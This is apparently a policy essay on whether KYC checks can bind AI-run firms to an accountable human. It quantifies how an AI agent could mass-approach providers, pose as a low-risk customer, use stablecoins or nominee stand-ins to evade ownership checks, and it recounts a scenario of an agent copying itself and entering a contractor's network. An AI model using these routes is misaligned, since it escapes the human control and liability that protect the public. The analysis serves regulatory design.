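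A firm paid only in stablecoins can buy from suppliers that accept them, but it usually needs ordinary money for wages, rent and taxes, and converting stablecoins normally means going through an exchange or another gatekeeper. Major issuers can also freeze tokens in a particular wallet, and the GENIUS Act requires American issuers to be able to obey lawful orders to do so. A court could therefore stop an AI-run firm from spending those tokens even if the court didn't know who was behind the firm, provided investigators had found the right wallet and the firm had not already moved the money.

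## What do the compliance rates imply for AI-run firms?

In the first shell-company study, 8.6% of approaches to incorporation providers (616 of 7,146) produced an offer that required no identification. Even at that low rate, a customer who wants an untraceable company can keep approaching providers until one makes such an offer.

### One offer is enough

Suppose a share p of approaches yields a non-compliant offer. If the approaches are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting at least one offer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 8.6%, eight approaches have a 51% chance of yielding at least one non-compliant offer.

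| Non-compliance rate | What it describes | Approaches for an even chance | Approaches for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Providers that replied, 2010–11 | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | All approaches to providers, 2020–21 | 7 | 22 |
| 8.6% | All approaches to providers, 2010–11 | 8 | 26 |
| 4% | Approaches to offshore providers, 2010–11 | 17 | 57 |
| 3.3% | Banks asked for an account, 2020–21 | 21 | 68 |
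| 0.1% | Invented, for comparison | 693 | 2,302 |

Halving a low non-compliance rate roughly doubles the number of approaches a customer needs, so even a large improvement in compliance may mean sending only a few more emails. Small disputes about the rate matter little for the same reason. Findley and colleagues pool the 2020–21 requests for companies with requests that providers arrange bank accounts, and report non-compliance of 4% in their text but 7.3% in their table. At 7.3%, a customer would need 10 approaches for an even chance of finding a non-compliant provider and 31 for a 90% chance.

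The calculation assumes that the customer picks providers at random, that providers don't warn each other, and that an offer leads to a company. Providers need not be alike. If 8.6% of providers always sold without identification and the rest never did, a customer picking from a long list would need as many approaches as if every provider lapsed 8.6% of the time. The average rate can't show which of these is true, but the difference matters after the first success. If the same providers are always lax, the customer can return to the one that sold to it, or give others that provider's name, and the next company takes a single email.

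Customers don't have to search at random either. An AI agent could pose as the low-risk customer, who needed nine approaches on average in Findley and colleagues' American sample. The agent would then have an even chance of succeeding within six approaches.

Offers that fall through lengthen the customer's search. If only one in ten offers led to a company, the customer would need 81 approaches for an even chance of getting one and 266 for a 90% chance. For a person, that is weeks of tedious work, the kind of effort the Dodgy Shopping Count measures. Software can write the emails, vary their wording and sort the replies at very little cost, so the count is a much weaker measure of how hard the search would be for an AI agent.

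In 2020–21 the researchers found more than 6,000 providers. If an agent wrote to 6,000 of them, it would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one non-compliant offer even if each provider had only a one-in-8,700 chance of making one. Providers might respond to large numbers of machine-written enquiries by ignoring all strangers, but that would also shut out honest foreign customers.

### Alternatives and successive stages

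Repeated approaches work because if one incorporation provider asks for a passport, the customer can try another, so only the laxest provider it can find matters. Nielson and Sharman recommend that evaluators assess several jurisdictions together instead of grading one country at a time. That fits the problem better, because a customer can combine a company from one country with a bank account in another.

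But a firm that trades in ordinary money needs a company, a bank account and access to a payment network. If every provider of any one of these were strict, the firm would be stopped, however lax the providers of the other two were.

Suppose an agent tries 30 providers and 30 banks, and the rates from the studies apply. It has a 93% chance of finding an untraceable company and a 64% chance of finding a bank that does not ask for the owner's identification. If these chances are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting both. Halving the providers' noncompliance rate would reduce this to 47%, while halving the banks' rate would reduce it to 37%. Tightening the banks' checks would therefore help more, even though they are already stricter, because the agent is very likely to find a lax provider.

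Incorporation is the least promising stage for uniformly strict checks. There are thousands of providers, many of them unregulated, and a company formed in one place can usually trade in another. Banks are a better candidate because governments license them everywhere, but about one in 30 still failed to comply in the experiment.

Payment networks have few operators, which makes a uniform rule easier to impose. But a network such as SWIFT carries messages between banks and has no direct relationship with their customers. It would have to rely on the banks' checks, and could enforce a standard only by excluding banks that failed to meet it.

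Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, suggest another possible stage for checks, when computing power is bought. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. A public registry would list its owners and the digital keys its agents use to prove their authority. AI agents need computing power to run, and they argue that sellers would prefer a registered A-corp as a customer because they could enforce their contracts with it. An agent that had escaped its company would, they write, be "effectively unbanked".

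Many sellers would probably prefer a registered customer, but a seller who is paid in advance has little need to sue. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to be insufficient and discuss making it compulsory.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how registration could spread through trade. Each organisation that admits only registered AI agents gives its business partners a reason to register theirs. If enough organisations did this, a company from a lax provider would be worth less, since fewer businesses would deal with it. At the start, though, an organisation that insists on registration mostly turns away customers.

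Stablecoins weaken bank checks because a firm that can earn and spend entirely in them can use a self-held wallet instead of a bank account. Such a firm might not even need to incorporate if it could do without limited liability and contracts in its own name. Strict checks at every bank would therefore be much more effective against a firm that runs a warehouse than against one that sells software and buys computing power.

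*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes one proposal for this gap, "Know Your Agent". A business would check who operates an agent, which legal person stands behind it, what it can do, and which wallets and spending limits it has. The agent should also have a human owner, and there should be a way to pause it. This comes close to requiring an accountable human, but the legal person can be a company, and a business that takes payment from one self-held wallet into another usually has no duty to make these checks.

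### Asking, verifying and establishing control

A firm can pass every gatekeeper's checks honestly and still have no accountable human. A gatekeeper must ask for a human, the identity given must be genuine, and that person must actually control the firm. Multiplying the three success rates gives the share of firms that meet all three conditions. The rates in this example are invented, and each applies only to the firms that remain after the row above.

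| Link | Invented success rate | Firms left out of 1,000 | What the audit studies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper asks for a human | 90% | 900 | Whether it asked, or said it would |
| The identity is genuine | 95% | 855 | Only whether it wanted certified documents |
| The person can direct or stop the firm | 60% | 513 | Nothing |

An audit study of these gatekeepers would report 90% compliance, although only 51% of the firms had an accountable human. If every gatekeeper asked, the share of firms with an accountable human would rise to 57%. If instead the success rate for control rose from 60% to 90%, with compliance still at 90%, that share would rise to 77%.

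The compliance rates in the real studies come from enquiries, so they also cannot show how often a forged passport would pass or how often the passport would belong to a stand-in.

Finding the true owner of an AI-run firm may not be enough to establish who can control it. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) gives the example of a founder with no technical background who simply pays for an AI service. She owns the company but has no influence over its decisions. She might still be legally registered as the beneficial owner and held liable. But a bank that had correctly verified her ownership would not know whether she could stop the agents.

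### Do the results carry over?

The experiments tested whether gatekeepers would serve a company without identifying its owner. Many AI-run firms will not need a gatekeeper that skips this check, because a founder who expects to keep the profits has good reason to supply her own passport. The non-compliance rates show how easily a firm could avoid naming anyone, but they understate how easily it could open an account without an accountable human, since a compliant bank would accept a real person who has no control over the firm.

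Email was a realistic way to approach banks. Findley and colleagues cite a 2014 US Senate report that documented its use across more than 20,000 accounts at a single bank. But most of the banks and providers never answered, and an AI agent that can complete an online application form does not need a reply, so the rates per approach understate how easy access is. Online forms may also make anonymity harder, because a form can require a passport before the applicant continues, while an employee answering an email can forget to ask for one.

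None of the emails said that software ran the company. If a gatekeeper works from a fixed list of documents, an AI-run firm that doesn't disclose this will be asked for the same documents as any other firm. A firm that does disclose it may be worse off, because banks might refuse it instead of asking who can switch off its agents. The banks in the experiment refused more of the most alarming customers but did not ask the rest for more. Refusing AI-run firms would reduce the number with accounts, but it would reward those that hid how they were run.

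The newest approaches date from 2021, before Britain began verifying directors' identities and before the United States stopped collecting ownership reports from American companies. A British company is now more likely to have a verified human on record than it was then, but an American company that never opens a bank account may have nobody on record.

Some remote identity checks now include a live selfie, as Meow's does, which makes it harder to submit someone else's passport without their knowledge. But AI-made documents and faces make it easier to pass under a false identity. Tax Justice Network warns that people could use AI to create an entirely fake nominee, but gives no figures for how often such fakes pass.

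Services with a built-in identity check probably ask customers to identify a human more reliably than the gatekeepers in the studies did. But it has probably become harder to infer whether that person controls the firm, because an AI agent can now do the work that once kept an owner involved.

### The case for licensing and inspection

People can draw three different conclusions from these results. The most optimistic is that gatekeepers could make AI-run firms name an accountable human if governments properly licensed and inspected the gatekeepers.

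Supporters can point out that the global average includes many providers that no government supervises. Jersey and the Cayman Islands, which license and inspect their providers, had no non-compliant replies. Enforcement also doesn't seem to require great wealth, since providers in developing countries did at least as well as those in rich ones. Findley and colleagues infer from this that rich countries are unwilling, rather than unable, to enforce the rules. They note that *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study, also found that rich countries were generally the worst offenders.

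Inspectors could also check more than passports. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, suggests that finding owners who hide behind layers of companies may require full disclosure of the ownership chain and sophisticated verification. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* advises reformers to consider how AI may affect company ownership and control, and to ensure that recorded owners are verified humans. These are recommendations, not evidence that such checks work, but they address failures that a passport scan would miss.

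A rule requiring disclosure of who controls a company can make it much riskier to stand in for the real controller. Under American securities law, anyone who directly or indirectly owns or controls more than 5% of a public company's shares must disclose their identity and voting power. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* considers how software might secretly control such a company. A disclosure that named no human owners would arouse suspicion, and nominees who claimed sole voting power they did not have would be committing securities fraud. LoPucki is generally pessimistic about controlling algorithmic companies, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle. But most companies are private and face no comparable public disclosure requirement.

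This case is strongest for banks, which governments already license. For incorporation providers, it depends on every important country joining in, or on banks turning away companies from those that do not. The banks in the experiment replied less often to companies from offshore centres, even though providers there were the most likely to ask for certified identification. Banks abroad may therefore do little to reward a country that tightens its rules.

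### The case that one lax provider is enough

A pessimist can reply that the strictest gatekeepers are irrelevant because an AI-run firm will go to the laxest. Jersey's perfect compliance record does not stop anyone from buying a company in Wyoming. An agent can search for a lax provider with little effort, and other agents can then use the one it finds. A decade of new ownership rules produced no visible improvement.

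LoPucki adds that software can legally have sole control of most types of company in most countries. Companies can also move to wherever the rules suit them, so he thinks it is virtually impossible for any single government to regulate companies controlled by algorithms. A country that demanded an accountable human would lose the firm's fees and might not stop it from trading there.

His own 2018 survey of eight foreign jurisdictions, including Germany, Britain, India, China and the Cayman Islands, makes the escape look somewhat harder. He found them generally less receptive to algorithmic companies than the United States. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders when it was formed, although these could be other companies.

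The pessimist's argument is convincing about companies but less so about other things a firm needs, such as a bank account. A lax provider needs only the registry's cooperation to keep selling companies, whereas a lax bank needs other banks to accept its transfers, and its supervisors can fine it or close it. The argument is therefore strongest for firms that can operate with stablecoins instead of a bank account.

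### The case that firms will supply a name without control

Gatekeepers will get a name from almost every AI-run firm, but the name will often belong to someone who does not control the firm.

Company law already allows a firm to name an accountable human who does not control it. Five of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey required companies that own other companies to designate humans to act for them. In most cases, the requirement seemed intended to make someone answerable rather than to give that person independent judgment. Under Indian law, for example, the designated partners of a limited liability partnership must file its documents and bear its penalties. LoPucki concluded that, outside Switzerland and China, software could hire such people and tell them what to do. In Britain, which requires one human director, the software could appoint two companies as directors to outvote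 the human.

The law can punish the people in these posts, but they may have no real power over the firm.

Some reformers would create this separation deliberately. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a European limited company whose operations an AI system would direct, while human-controlled entities carry the formal liability. The plan is for a legally supervised experiment, not an attempt to hide, but the humans named in the company's papers would still not be making its decisions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AI systems legal personality could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". An AI-run company can let people hide in the same way without any new kind of legal person.

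Even an honest owner may be unable to prevent harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits him because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The FBI found him easily, but he had no idea what the AI agents were doing. Arbel and colleagues compare KYC checks to tying an AI's actions to a human, which they consider the easier part of the problem. They argue that the law must also penalise the AI-run company itself by taking assets its agents need.

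Naming a person can still be useful if that person is liable, as New Zealand's experience with nominee directors suggests. Tax Justice Network proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. Colombia's definition already counts rights to dividends and similar benefits. The wider definition could cover someone who told an AI agent to make money and never formally owned the company the agent created. That person could be sued but might not be able to stop the agent. If the firm kept all its profits, the definition would identify nobody.

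Making gatekeepers ask for identification more often, without changing what they ask for, would most likely lead AI-run firms to name nominees who do not control them. Nominees are cheap, and American banks have only a light duty to check who controls a firm. The audit studies cannot confirm this prediction because they did not measure control.

### Checks after the account opens

A bank's duties continue after it accepts a customer, and here repetition works against the firm, because a weak check can become quite strong if the bank keeps repeating it. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has a 5% chance each month of noticing that nobody controls a particular firm. The same formula gives a 46% chance that the bank will notice within a year, and a better than even chance by the fourteenth month.

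That requires the bank to monitor transactions, which TD Bank mostly did not do. It also requires software that can interpret transactions made by AI agents. Gorelov argues that an assistant that checks a balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings can confuse systems designed to spot abnormal human behaviour. An AI-run firm might set off so many false alarms that staff stopped taking them seriously, or its agents might learn which payments attract attention. Gorelov offers no data on either possibility.

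An AI-run firm's decision-maker can also change while its customer file stays the same. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends ongoing checks because an agent may receive an update, gain new tools or move to a different model provider. A bank would expect to hear that a company had replaced its chief executive, but nobody may think to tell it that a different AI model now runs the firm.

A bank or a court can freeze an account, and an issuer can freeze stablecoins, before anyone knows who is responsible. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes a similar point about A-corps, whose assets would be listed under their own names, where courts could find and confiscate them. A freeze also gives anyone with a stake in the firm a reason to come forward, and if nobody does, the bank has learned something it did not learn from the application form.

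A firm whose account is frozen may still hold money in other accounts or wallets, and its agents can easily apply for more. A mistaken freeze can also leave a lawful business unable to pay its staff. Freezing accounts is better suited to stopping a firm already under suspicion than to screening all AI-run firms.

A bank could test control more directly by asking the named person to suspend the agents' access to the account and then restore it. None of the rules for banks described so far requires this. A stand-in might pass by doing as she was told, but she would still have shown that she could suspend the agents' access. If she could also be held liable for leaving the agents running, she would be much closer to an accountable human than someone who had only supplied a passport. The test would have to cover the firm's other accounts too, or the agents could keep operating through those.

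### What does the check select for?

A check changes which AI-run firms get accounts, and firms can adapt to it. Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms apply to banks that accept 95% of the firms that name a real person and 10% of those that name nobody. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Named human can stop the firm | Human on paper only | Names nobody | Share with an accountable human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
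| First applicants | 400 | 300 | 300 | 40% |
| Accepted | 380 | 285 | 30 | 55% |
| Applicants after 200 firms hire a stand-in | 400 | 500 | 100 | 40% |
| Accepted | 380 | 475 | 10 | 44% |

The check helps at first because it removes most of the firms that name nobody. Once 200 of those firms have hired stand-ins, most of the gain disappears, but a regulator who counted names would still see steady improvement because 99% of the accepted firms now name someone.

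Whether firms adapt in this way depends largely on what each option costs. A founder who is still involved can keep a working off switch for almost nothing, so she has no reason to hire a stand-in to pass the check. A firm without such a founder would have to pay someone to understand and watch the agents. Mossack Fonseca charged $150 a year for a nominee director, and at that price the firm would have reason to name a nominee with no real control instead. Liability makes stand-ins more expensive and a test of control makes them less useful, so both reduce the advantage of hiring one.

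A highly paid director does not necessarily control the firm, though. LoPucki notes that directors of large public companies typically earned $200,000 to $400,000 a year for about four to eight meetings, and that prominent people willingly served on Facebook's board although Mark Zuckerberg could remove them at any time. He thinks software in control of a public company could recruit similar directors, at least until such companies got a bad name. Reputable directors would reassure a bank more than a part-time worker paid by the signature would, but they might have no more power over the firm.

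Checks can also favor persistent applicants. If a bank wrongly refuses an honest firm, its founder may give up after two or three attempts, while a firm whose agents apply to every bank on a list will keep going. If the honest firm withdraws, the share of AI-run firms with an accountable human would fall, even if every bank applied the same standard to both firms.

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to have a healthier effect. If an A-corp's managers give power to AI agents with conflicting goals, those agents will waste its assets and the company will fail. The survivors would be companies that pursue consistent goals and avoid breaking the law, because damages would cost them resources. This plausibly explains why the survivors would be well organised, but a well-organised company can protect its assets either by obeying the law or by avoiding detection. LoPucki, who expects algorithmic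 companies to prosper first in crime, points out that a legal identity lets them trade while concealing that software controls them. Arbel and colleagues' prediction therefore holds only if authorities can find and seize the assets of companies that cause harm.
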